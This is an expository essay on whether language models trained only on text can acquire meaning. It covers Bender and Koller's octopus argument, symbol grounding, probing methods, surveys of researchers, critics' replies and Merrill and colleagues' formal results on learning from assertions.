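# Whether language modelling alone can yield representations of meaning

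## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict words, or pieces of words, from the text around them. Most chatbots began this way, before their makers trained them further on sample conversations and human ratings. Computational linguists and philosophers of language have long disputed whether the prediction stage alone can give a model any representation of what the words mean.

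The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known negative answer in *Climbing towards NLU*, where they argued that a system exposed only to the form of language cannot learn meaning, even in principle. A year later, William Merrill and colleagues proved that, for some languages, a learner who receives only assertions of equality cannot recover the semantics. Those who disagree with Bender and Koller do so for different reasons. Some hold that text carries traces of meaning that a good enough learner can pick up. Others think meaning never required contact with the world. Still others think a model's words refer to things because the people who wrote the text were referring to them.

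### What prediction leaves behind

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4's software cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", according to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Take the sentence "The cat is on the mat." In next-token training the model receives "The cat is on the" and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

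P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that number, about 1.6. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of about 0.7. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make "mat" slightly more probable, and the process repeats with another stretch of text. Large models train on trillions of tokens this way.

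Masked-token training hides a token anywhere in the sentence, as in "The cat ___ on the mat", and the model predicts it from the words on both sides. Google's BERT, from 2018, learned mainly this way, while OpenAI's GPT models use next-token prediction. Both methods train a model to predict text from text, and Bender and Koller's argument covers both because they define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings.

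The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, with each layer mixing in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the one in a sentence about loans. Nobody specifies what the vectors should encode. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, and the two sides disagree about the internal states that result.

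The hope that such vectors capture something of meaning is older than today's models. In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that one could infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, and J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The Word2Vec system demonstrated the idea strikingly in 2013. Subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" gives a result close to its vector for "queen".

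Pointing out that a language model only predicts tokens does not settle whether it can represent meaning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this argument the redescription fallacy because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They are right that the inference fails, but this shows only that a predictor might have acquired something more, and leaves open whether it can acquire meaning.

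### Form, standing meaning and communicative intent

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls "Slab!" to an assistant, who brings one. The *form* of this utterance is its observable side, a burst of sound or, on paper, four letters and an exclamation mark. Its *standing meaning* is what the word contributes whenever anyone uses it, by the conventions of English. Roughly, it picks out broad, flat, thick pieces of stone or concrete. The *communicative intent* is what the builder wants to bring about on this occasion, which is for the assistant to fetch a slab. If a slab later slips from the hoist and the builder shouts the same word to make someone jump aside, the form and standing meaning are the same but the intent is different.

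Bender and Koller write these distinctions as two relations. Let E be the set of expressions, S the set of standing meanings and I the set of communicative intents. The conventions of a language supply a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their standing meanings. A second relation, M ⊆ E × I, pairs expressions with the intents people can use them to convey. A listener recovers an expression's standing meaning through C, then works out the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. The second step can be long. In an example Bender and Koller borrow, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out that the name stands for a pose with one hand inside the coat.

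They reserve "meaning" for M, and "understanding" for the process of getting from an expression to the intent. Their negative claim also covers C, because they hold that standing meanings have interpretations, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. So on their account, both relations involve something outside language. A connection between expressions and something outside language, such as perception, action or the running of a program, is usually called *grounding*.

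The two relations need separate treatment because an argument that M cannot be learned from text may not apply to C. Someone can accept that no amount of text reveals what a particular builder wanted on a particular morning and still hold that text determines what "slab" contributes to a sentence.

### Denotation, truth conditions and entailment

Theories of standing meaning usually assign each expression a value, called its *denotation*. "3 + 4" denotes the number seven, and "the heaviest slab on the site" denotes a particular slab. Theorists commonly take a whole sentence to denote its truth conditions, represented as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which it is true. *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. A theorist can stipulate denotations, but what a word refers to depends on facts about the word and its users,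 and philosophers disagree about which facts.

A small example shows how the pieces fit. Suppose only two things can vary, whether the slab is on the cart and whether it is raining. That gives four worlds:

| World | Slab on the cart? | Raining? |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes |
| w₂ | yes | no |
| w₃ | no | yes |
| w₄ | no | no |

"The slab is on the cart" denotes {w₁, w₂}, "It is raining" denotes {w₁, w₃}, and the two sentences joined by "and" denote {w₁}. One sentence *entails* another when the second is true in every situation where the first is true, so the first sentence's set is a subset of the second's. Since {w₁} is a subset of {w₁, w₂}, the combined sentence entails "The slab is on the cart".

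Suppose a learner knows every entailment among these three sentences and nothing else. The joint sentence entails each of its halves, and neither half entails the other. These relations would still hold if "The slab is on the cart" and "It is raining" swapped meanings. So the learner knows the logical structure of the little language but cannot tell which sentence to use when it rains. A richer language has more sentences and usually allows fewer such swaps. The two sides disagree about how much ambiguity remains in a language the size of English, and whether what remains matters for meaning.

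### Three questions and two thought experiments

People who argue about whether language models grasp meaning are often arguing about different questions. The *information question* is whether text contains enough to fix the meanings of the expressions in it. This question concerns the data, so a proof could in principle answer it before any model is trained. The *extraction question* is whether a given model, trained in a given way, recovers what the text contains. Answering it requires examining trained models. The *understanding question* is whether a system that recovered everything in the text would thereby understand the language. The answer depends largely on what one takes understanding to be. All three questions are distinct from whether a model is conscious.

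Text can contain a rule that a model trained on it does not extract. Written instructions for long multiplication are all over the web, but the GPT models that the computer scientist Yejin Choi tested in late 2023 had not extracted the general rule from them. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the models had seemed good at multiplication but became very bad at it with three- and four-digit numbers.

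John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, bears on the question of understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person follows the rules to answer written questions in Chinese, and any Chinese speaker would accept the answers. Searle held that the person understands none of it, and concluded that manipulating symbols by their shape is never enough to grasp what they mean. Early critics replied that the person is only one component, and that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and paper.

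Searle assumes that the room's answers are flawless. Bender and Koller do not assume this of a model trained only on form. They think its answers would eventually expose its lack of understanding, because it cannot connect words to the world, and they try to show how with a thought experiment about an octopus tapping a telegraph cable. They also note that Searle's room uses only form when it runs, but whoever wrote its rule book could have known Chinese. With a language model, even the process that produces the rules has only form to work with.

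The classic argument on the information question comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990. He described someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each word is defined only by more Chinese words, so the search never leaves the dictionary. Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He held that at least some symbols must connect to sensory representations, and that the rest can then derive their meaning from those symbols. He acknowledged that scholars decipher dead languages from texts alone, but attributed their success to their knowledge of a first language and their experience of the world.

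Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trace the whole debate about language models to this problem. The dictionary is an imperfect stand-in for a model's training text, because a large corpus also contains reports, quarrels, recipes and instructions that people wrote while dealing with actual things. The dictionary story cannot settle whether such use leaves enough of a trace to break the circle, which is the information question again.

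### Reading a model's internal states

The extraction question requires a way to find out what a model's vectors encode. The standard tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from those vectors. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey illustrates it with grammatical number. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has to respond to the plural "keys" and not to the nearer, singular "cabinet". To look for information about number, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the vectors at one layer, labels each sentence's subject as singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the vectors carry that information.

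That result is easy to over-read. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself, so that its success reflects its training more than anything the model had learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested checking for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns those too, its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the model.

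The other problem is that a system can contain information that doesn't affect what the system does. Tree rings record past rainfall quite accurately, but the tree makes no use of the record. A vector with thousands of entries will likewise correlate with many properties that have no effect on the model's output.

To show that a model uses information, researchers *intervene* by changing its internal state and checking whether the output changes to match. When Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's vectors in 2022, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. Millière and Buckner add that even this is not enough for representation in the sense philosophers usually intend, because a representation can be mistaken, and calling a state mistaken requires a theory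 of what it was supposed to be about.

Grammatical number is also a fact about language, so evidence on meaning has to come from applying the same methods to properties of the situations that text describes. There is less evidence of this kind. Van Duijn and colleagues consider the evidence from interventions on linguistic understanding sparse. They note that such work needs access to a model's weights, which has mostly confined it to small models and narrow tasks.

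### How researchers have divided

Bender told Quanta Magazine that she and Koller wrote their paper hoping to end a recurring argument on Twitter. "It did not put an end to it," she said. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick calls the period that followed the "understanding wars". Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, wrote a paper-length blog post arguing against their paper, and was later first author of a survey that measured how far opinion had split.

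Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. The 327 respondents they report on had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, and made up about 5% of those who qualified. One survey item was the claim that some generative model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents also predicted the result, and their average guess of 49% was close.

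Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or from sensors and actuators. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents apparently believe that a model can learn to understand language from text alone, but that text-only tests cannot measure this understanding.

The even split is less reliable than it looks. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the membership of the field's main professional association. A more representative sample might well have found less than half agreeing, though it would also have included many more researchers from Asia, whose views the survey barely captured. Men agreed more often than women, 58% to 37%. The item also used the word "could", so agreeing implied nothing about the models of 2022. Michael and colleagues deliberately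 left "understand" undefined. Respondents might have disagreed because they thought text lacks the necessary information, or because they thought no program could understand, and the totals do not distinguish the two.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, from fields including neuroscience and cognitive science as well as NLP. Asked which abilities current systems such as ChatGPT lack, 36% ticked language understanding and 63% ticked consciousness. Højer and colleagues read the first figure as a change in opinion since 2022, but they polled a different population about different systems, ones with a good deal of training beyond text prediction. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks the system has the ability, since 47% did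 not tick embodiment even though ChatGPT has no body.

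## Bender and Koller's argument that form cannot teach meaning

When Bender and Koller wrote their paper, BERT and GPT-2 were the large models of the day, and other researchers had begun to say that such models understood language. Bender and Koller argued that text lacks something a learner needs to learn meaning, so a bigger or better-designed model, or more text, would not help. This is an answer to the information question, and they thought they could reach it by reasoning alone.

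### The argument in steps

According to Bender and Koller, a speaker with a communicative intent *i* chooses an expression *e* whose standing meaning suits *i*, and the listener has to work out *i* from *e*. A written record of the conversation contains the expressions but not the intents.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Meaning is the relation M between expressions and communicative intents. People get from one to the other through C, which relates expressions to standing meanings.
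2. Both relations lead outside language, because intents are about some world and standing meanings need interpretations.
3. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
4. Nobody can learn a relation between expressions and something else from expressions alone.
5. So a language model cannot learn M or C.

The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth premise. The first is a definition, and the third follows from what Bender and Koller mean by a language model. People often talk about things nobody can see or touch, but this does not contradict the second premise, because Bender and Koller count bank accounts, file systems and purely hypothetical worlds as outside language.

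Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it cannot connect its utterances to the world. This prediction depends on an extra premise, that a speaker who lacks the meaning relation M will eventually write something that reveals this. They use the octopus story to make this premise believable.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time O learns to predict B's replies very accurately and notices which words turn up in similar contexts. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

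At first A only wants to chat about her day, and O does well using only patterns in form. Bender and Koller accept that O could produce new sentences of the kind B used to send. Small talk mostly has a social function, so a reply only has to be coherent as text.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to and can't build the catapult. But O has seen "mango" and "nail" in similar contexts, and B used to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller argue that she has supplied all the meaning herself. People who write English sentences usually mean something by them, so A assumes that the sender does too. She works out the standing meaning of the reply, adds her guesses about B's state of mind, and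 arrives at an intent that O never had.

Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. A stock reply is useless because she needs advice that fits the sticks and the bear. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the test at this point, if A survived long enough to notice the deception.

Bender and Koller themselves say that the last stage requires reasoning and creative thinking as well as a mapping from words to things. Someone who knew what "bear" and "stick" mean might still have no useful advice, so O's failure would not show which of these O lacked.

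Bender and Koller also tried the request on a real model, GPT-2. Its five continuations included advice to punch the bear and run to the store, and advice to hold the sticks overhead until the heart stops. They thought the model had learned which activities go with bears and sticks without knowing what any of the words meant. They then had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This is the easiest prediction in the paper to check, and later text-only models proved it wrong.

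### Programs and photographs

Two further thought experiments remove the need for advice and creativity, and so isolate the learning of the meaning relation. In the first, someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs. The trainers then ask the model to run a program and report the result. In a programming language, standing meaning and intent are nearly the same, because its designers made it unambiguous. Bender and Koller therefore take the meaning of a program *e* to be the function *i* from its inputs to its outputs. J is the set of pairs (*e*, *i*), and the training data contain only the first member of each pair.

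In the other case, a model learns from English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two. It must then answer questions about a new picture, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. This model has data from both sides of the relation and lacks only the pairing between them.

Bender and Koller readily call both tests ridiculous and unfair, because the training data lacks the information needed to pass them. The form of a Java program, they say, does not include information on how to execute it, and English sentences, without any signal of intent, include no information about which things in the world a speaker might be referring to.

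The photographs are the better illustration because they show that putting some of the world into the training data isn't enough if nothing connects it to the words. But the task may still be possible. Photographs have their own patterns, such as dogs appearing with leads and grass, and boats with water. If the patterns among words resemble those among pictures closely enough, a learner might match the two collections by their structure. Whether they do is an empirical question.

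### What children need

Bender and Koller cite research on language acquisition to answer the common reply that children seem to pick up language just by hearing it. Catherine Snow and colleagues noted in 1976 that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Patricia Kuhl reported in 2007 that infants learning English could learn to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

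Joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it, seems to be what matters. Dare Baldwin found in 1995 that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar had found in 1986 that toddlers had larger vocabularies when their caregivers named whatever the child was already looking at. Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff found that babies who more readily followed an adult's gaze while making sounds at 10 or 11 months tended to understand more words seven or eight months later.

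This is good evidence against the claim that children learn language from exposure alone, but much weaker evidence that machines can't learn meaning from form. Television shows people and objects while the words are spoken, so the children who failed to learn from it were not simply missing something outside language to connect the words to. Kuhl's infants were learning to tell sounds apart, which is a matter of form. If babies need a live partner even for that, they differ from language models, which learn a great deal about form from exposure. Bender and Koller conclude that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form either, but an infant's needs are a poor guide to what a language model can learn from a trillion words.

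### Objections they answered, and what they conceded

Bender and Koller had been arguing about this with colleagues for a year and a half, and their paper closes with replies to the objections they kept hearing. Some of the replies concede nothing. When accused of defining "meaning" to suit themselves, they answer that they made the definition as general as they could. They say a learner might get some kind of deep grammatical structure from form alone, but calling that meaning would ignore what people use language for. When told that there is an enormous amount of text to learn from, they answer that the amount doesn't matter, since the octopus in their thought experiment can listen for as long as he likes.

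In other replies, Bender and Koller concede that extra data can teach meaning to the extent that the data represent intents. They also say their argument does not apply to systems trained further on some labelled tasks. A reading-comprehension dataset specifies how pieces of text are related in meaning, and an inference dataset gives pairs of sentences labels such as "entailed". Such labels go beyond form, so a model that learns from them might learn some aspects of meaning.

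Bender and Koller also concede that BERT, a text-only model, has "probably learned something about meaning", in the way that grammar captures something about meaning. Its vectors reflect similarity between words. But they hold that a vector is not a standing meaning, because it lacks an interpretation, or an intent, because nobody could build a catapult from it. They conclude that large models pick up "some reflection of meaning", and they don't dispute its practical value.

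Bender and Koller had reason to be wary of crediting the models with understanding meaning. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but did no better than chance once they added copies of the test items with one part negated. The model had been relying on which words tended to go with which answer. Tom McCoy and colleagues found that BERT often judged whether one sentence follows from another by how much their words overlapped. It did significantly worse than chance on items designed to make that shortcut fail.

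Someone pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer states what a function should return for a given input. They concede that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these inputs and outputs in the training data. But they add that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

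But a unit test is a string of characters in a file, so it counts as form under Bender and Koller's definition, which includes the bytes of a digital text. Either some form carries grounding, then, or "form alone" excludes parts of the text that real models train on. English also has many passages that serve a similar purpose, such as definitions, captions, corrections and worked sums. William Merrill and colleagues later posed a formal question based on the idea of assertions.

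Bender and Koller also name a result that would seem to contradict their conclusion. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples, and the result would be for such systems to match ordinary ones. This is like the photograph case, with French text in place of the pictures, and success would mean that a learner can match two unpaired collections by structure. Bender and Koller add that accurate translation may not require understanding either language. That may be right, but anyone who gives this reply can no longer treat the translation result as a test of the thesis.

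### Whether the conclusion follows

The fourth premise is that nobody can learn a relation between expressions and something else from expressions alone. In his essay on the paper, *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael (2020) points out that the same reasoning would rule out learning about any latent variable, a quantity that affects the data without appearing in them. Statisticians estimate latent variables all the time. His example is the hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and influences what an observer sees.

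A small case shows what such a learner can and can't recover. Suppose that the weather on B's island is wet or dry, equally often, and that each day has a 90% chance of repeating the weather of the day before. Every evening B sends one of two made-up words. On wet days B sends "blick" 80% of the time and "dax" otherwise, and on dry days the other way round. The octopus sees only the words. If B were tossing a coin, the words from successive days would match half the time. In fact they match 64.4% of the time, and words two days apart match 61.5% of the time. In general, words *k* days apart match with probability

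½ + ½(2p − 1)²(2q − 1)ᵏ

where *q* is the chance that the weather repeats and *p* is the chance of "blick" on a wet day. Suppose the octopus assumes that some hidden state of this kind lies behind the words. The excess over one half shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each extra day, which gives *q* = 0.9. The size of the excess then gives (2p − 1)² = 0.36, so *p* is either 0.8 or 0.2.

Although no message mentioned the weather, the octopus now knows that the words depend on a persistent hidden state, how long that state tends to last, and how closely the words follow it. It still can't choose between 0.8 and 0.2, so it doesn't know whether "blick" goes with wet days or dry ones. It also doesn't know that the hidden state is weather.

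"No intents in the signal" has two readings. The weaker is that the intents are not among the items in the data, which is true of all text. The much stronger is that the data carry no information about the intents, and Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on something close to this. The weather case shows that the weaker reading doesn't imply the stronger one. Bender and Koller partly accept this when they write that whatever O learns is a reflection of the speakers' intents and of the meaning relation. Their statement that English sentences include no information about what speakers refer to is too strong.

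Bender and Koller could use a more defensible premise: many different ways of connecting words to the world would produce the same text, as the two values of *p* do here, so text alone never determines which one is right. This supports the narrower conclusion that a text-only learner cannot establish the final link between its vocabulary and the world. It leaves open how much the learner can get before that link, which may be a great deal.

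Michael supports this point with an example about colour words. Suppose O has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on three scales, light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what the scales are. O then swims to the surface, and A shows him what "light", "warm", "saturated" and their opposites look like. He can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has ever shown him anything lavender. Michael argues that O can only have learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land".

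Bender granted something close to this in the online chat at the 2020 conference. She wrote that patterns in language hold a lot of information, so a learner with "a toe hold somewhere" could in principle combine it with that structure and get "a long ways". Another participant, Jesse Dunietz, said the important question was how much grounding a learner could derive from a very small toehold and vast amounts of text. I think Dunietz was right, and the claim that form cannot teach meaning leaves that question open.

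The text itself might even give a model some access to meaning. A model predicting Java code will often have to continue something like `assertEquals(square(3), `, and to do that well, it has to work out what the function returns. Michael argues that the model doesn't need to be told that unit tests are special, because running the function is part of predicting the next token. He adds that programmers nearly always index a list with whole numbers that fall within its length, so the way they write indices carries some less obvious information about the arithmetic that produced them.

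However, programmers have habits in choosing which cases to test, and this favours Bender and Koller's argument. If they prefer small round numbers, for example, a learner may mistake that preference for a fact about how Java runs. Michael concedes that if such biases are systematic, it may be impossible to separate them from how the language actually works.

Any learner also needs some bias, or it cannot choose among the endless theories that fit its data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper on teaching the debate to undergraduates, proposes a preference for simple theories. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who predicted the movements of the planets long before they knew what caused them. They tried several wrong theories, some of which needed circles upon circles to fit the observations. An octopus might likewise consider every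 theory of life above the water and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller were wrong about arithmetic because they overlooked how much such a preference can help a learner.

Simplicity solves only part of the problem. It can favour a theory with one hidden weather state over a theory with fifty, but it can't determine whether "blick" goes with wet or dry days, because those two theories are equally simple. The astronomers also had an advantage over the octopus, since they could see the planets and knew what their numbers described. Guerzhoy suggests a way to establish some links between words and the world from the text alone, by asking students whether constants such as π might serve as anchors. π is the same under the sea as on land, so an octopus that knew some geometry might recognise circles in the conversation. This looks promising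 for mathematics, but less so for everyday objects such as coconuts.

### Behaviour or what lies behind it

It is hard to say what the octopus test tests. Many readers took it as a challenge. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave the bear prompt to GPT-3 and, with some effort, got reasonable advice. Others asked whether B would have done any better without ever having heard of bears. Michael thinks both responses miss the point, because the story was meant to illustrate the thesis rather than prove it. On this reading, the test is about why B answers as he does, and a model that reproduces park-service advice about bears doesn't arrive at its answer the way B does.

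The paper makes both a claim about what the learner's input lacks and a prediction about its behaviour, and Bender and Koller seem to differ on which to emphasise. In the conference chat, Bender wrote that the point wasn't really whether O could fool A, and that the story was there to show what is missing from O's input. Koller agreed with a summary on which some test will always distinguish a form-based system from one that understands, and added that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the form-only learner.

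Bender and Koller predict that the system will fail some test, which is very hard to refute because passing any particular test doesn't rule out failing another. Michael notes that failed tests are no more decisive, since a model can fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. When Allyson Ettinger gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a ___", its first two guesses were "robin" and "bird". This could be because BERT doesn't understand "not", but it could also be because BERT learned to predict what people write, and people don't write only the truth. Nor do they mention things in proportion to how common they are. They mention black sheep more often than their numbers warrant, because white sheep aren't worth mentioning. GPT-2's advice about bears may also not reflect a failure to understand meaning, since its task was to continue a piece of web text, and plenty of web text is silly.

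A deeper problem with the prediction is that O's lack of a link to the world would not be what exposes him. Suppose he has learned everything the messages determine and lacks only the link between words and things. His messages would be the same whichever way he connected the words to things he has never seen, so A could not detect the gap over a telegraph cable. A would have to hold up a coconut and a mango and ask which is which, and the cable doesn't allow that. If O's messages do go wrong, then he has missed some regularity in how B writes, and the argument has not shown that nobody could learn that regularity from B's writing.

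Bender and Koller's best answer is that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. O would fail if it could only memorise, but a short procedure can cover infinitely many cases. For example, someone who has learned to carry digits can add numbers that nobody has ever written down.

Michael gives Bender and Koller a better reason to expect O to fail. A learner that only watches may never find out what causes what. If bears were rare in the old messages and then become common, earlier patterns may stop holding, and O will keep relying on them. This worry is serious, but it applies to any learner that watches without acting. An octopus with a silent film of the islands and no text would have the same trouble.

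Michael later called the essay a "takedown" in Quanta Magazine, but it agrees with Bender and Koller more than that word suggests. Its last part argues that learning meaning may depend less on what a model does than on how it does it. It also gives what is probably the best reason to doubt that text teaches truth conditions. A model trained on the web that seems to store facts could equally be storing what encyclopedias report, what most people believe or what American schools teach. These mostly agree with the facts and with each other, and nothing in the training singles out the facts, so whoever uses the model has to supply the notion of a fact.

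### What the authors have said since

Neither author has withdrawn the argument. In slides from a talk to linguists, Bender (2024) allowed that the distribution of words gives a clue to similarity of meaning, but insisted that it gives "nothing like understanding". She put the fourth premise more bluntly to TIME, saying that to expect a system to learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic". This claim has the same two readings as before. In the weather case, the weather isn't in the data, yet the octopus learns quite a lot about it.

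In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that a chatbot makes sense only because its users make sense of it, a point she and Koller had illustrated with the coconut catapult. She also said that the claim that chatbots understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, including access to the training data. Without that access, a good answer may show only how closely a system models text it has already seen. Bubeck replied that understanding is in the eye of the beholder, and that people can judge it only by probing a system in conversation. A month later Quanta Magazine quoted her calling the general shift towards chatbots "a dead end".

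Bender (2026) shifts the emphasis in her most recent statement, the February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, arguing that "the meaning is not in the text" at all. Someone who knows the language can get from a text to its standing meaning, but she calls this only the first step. Common sense and the links between sentences then determine what a speaker has publicly committed to, and further reasoning determines what follows from that. In her example, someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and another person says yes. The first concludes that the second thinks the umbrella is a good idea. The second protests that they never said so, and the words alone don't determine who is right.

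The umbrella example is a persuasive argument that text cannot teach M. It does little to show that text cannot teach C, the relation between expressions and their standing meanings, because the people in the example already know what "raining" and "umbrella" mean. Bender and Koller claimed in 2020 that a model could learn neither relation from text alone, and their critics have mostly attacked the claim about C.

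In the abstract of a talk, *LLMs for language and reasoning*, Koller (2026) grants that large models write impressive text and program code and seem to encode unprecedented amounts of knowledge about the world, though he calls this knowledge faulty and inconsistent. He still holds that the way developers train them "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding". This is weaker than the 2020 claim that a model trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, because a system could learn a good deal of meaning and still fall short of human-level understanding. The new claim is also broader in one respect, because Koller's example is ChatGPT, whose training includes human ratings of its answers, and the 2020 paper had set aside systems that learn from more than form. To cover ChatGPT, he needs a further argument that such ratings don't supply what the text left out.

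## The proof that assertions are not always enough

Bender and Koller admitted that the unit tests in a large collection of Java code might teach a learner some of what the code means, but didn't say how much. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues turned this into a mathematical question, using Python instead of Java.

In the line `x = 3; assert x == 3`, the `assert` command stops the program with an error if the comparison after it is false. Programmers mostly keep code that passes its tests, so a learner who finds this line on the web can guess that `x` and `3` have the same value once `x = 3` has run. From enough similar lines with other names and numbers, the learner could work out what assignment does without running a program. English has looser counterparts, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", from which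 a reader can learn that two descriptions fit one animal.

The learner needs to know what `assert` means. In *Ungrounded Meaning*, a blog post about the paper, Yao (2021) calls this the only toehold the learner gets. The question is how much more it can learn from there.

### Denotations, queries and representations

An expression's denotation can depend on the text around it. Merrill and colleagues write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the denotation of an expression e in a context κ = ⟨l, r⟩, where l is the text to its left and r the text to its right. In a language of integer sums, ⟦2+6 | λ, +4⟧ = 8 (λ is the empty string), because 2+6 denotes 8 in 2+6+4. An expression that makes no sense in its context, such as a plus sign on its own, gets the null value ∅.

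A language is *strongly transparent* if every expression has the same denotation in every context where it is valid, including on its own. In symbols, for every e and κ, either ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e | λ²⟧ ≠ ∅ or ⟦e | κ⟧ = ∅, where λ² is the empty context. A language of integer sums is strongly transparent. Python is not, since `x + 6` equals 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`, and has no value on its own. English is not strongly transparent either, because of pronouns, among other things.

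The *assertion oracle* is an idealised stand-in for all the unit tests anyone could write. Given two expressions and a context, it returns

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can ask the oracle any questions it chooses, as many as it likes, and rely on the answers. Merrill and colleagues deliberately gave it much more help than real text provides. They reason that if a learner fails even with this help, it would also fail with ordinary text.

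The learner's task is *emulation*, which involves two programs. The first, μ, takes an expression, puts a finite number of questions to the oracle and produces a representation of the expression. The second, δ, takes two representations and a context and decides whether the two expressions have the same denotation there. It may not consult the oracle. A class of languages is emulatable if a single pair of programs gets this right for every language L in the class, every context, and every two expressions valid in that context:

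⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ in L ⟺ δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = yes

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) compares μ to a model in training and δ to a probe that reads the trained model's frozen vectors. The comparison is loose because δ can be any program, however powerful, while a probe is deliberately small.

The definition concerns a class of languages because there would be nothing to learn if the language were known in advance. The learner starts with only the class and must use the oracle to narrow down which language in it is the target.

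### Transparent languages can be emulated

By Theorem 1, a learner can emulate the class of all strongly transparent languages. In the proof, the learner orders all possible strings, shortest first. To represent an expression, it goes through the list and queries the oracle, always in the empty context, to check whether each string has the same denotation as the expression. It stops at the first match and outputs that string's position in the list.

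Suppose the language has only digits and a plus sign, and the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. For 2+2, the oracle returns four noes and then a yes at 4, the fifth string. For 4, it returns the same answers, since 4 equals itself. Both expressions get the number 5, and δ only has to check whether two numbers match.

The search always ends, because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same denotation. If they have the same denotation, the same strings on the list are equal to both, so both searches stop at the same place. Conversely, if both searches stop at the same place, both expressions equal the string found there, so they equal each other. This argument applies to the empty context, and strong transparency extends the result to other contexts. Without it, 2+2 and 4 might have the same denotation on their own but different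 ones inside a longer program.

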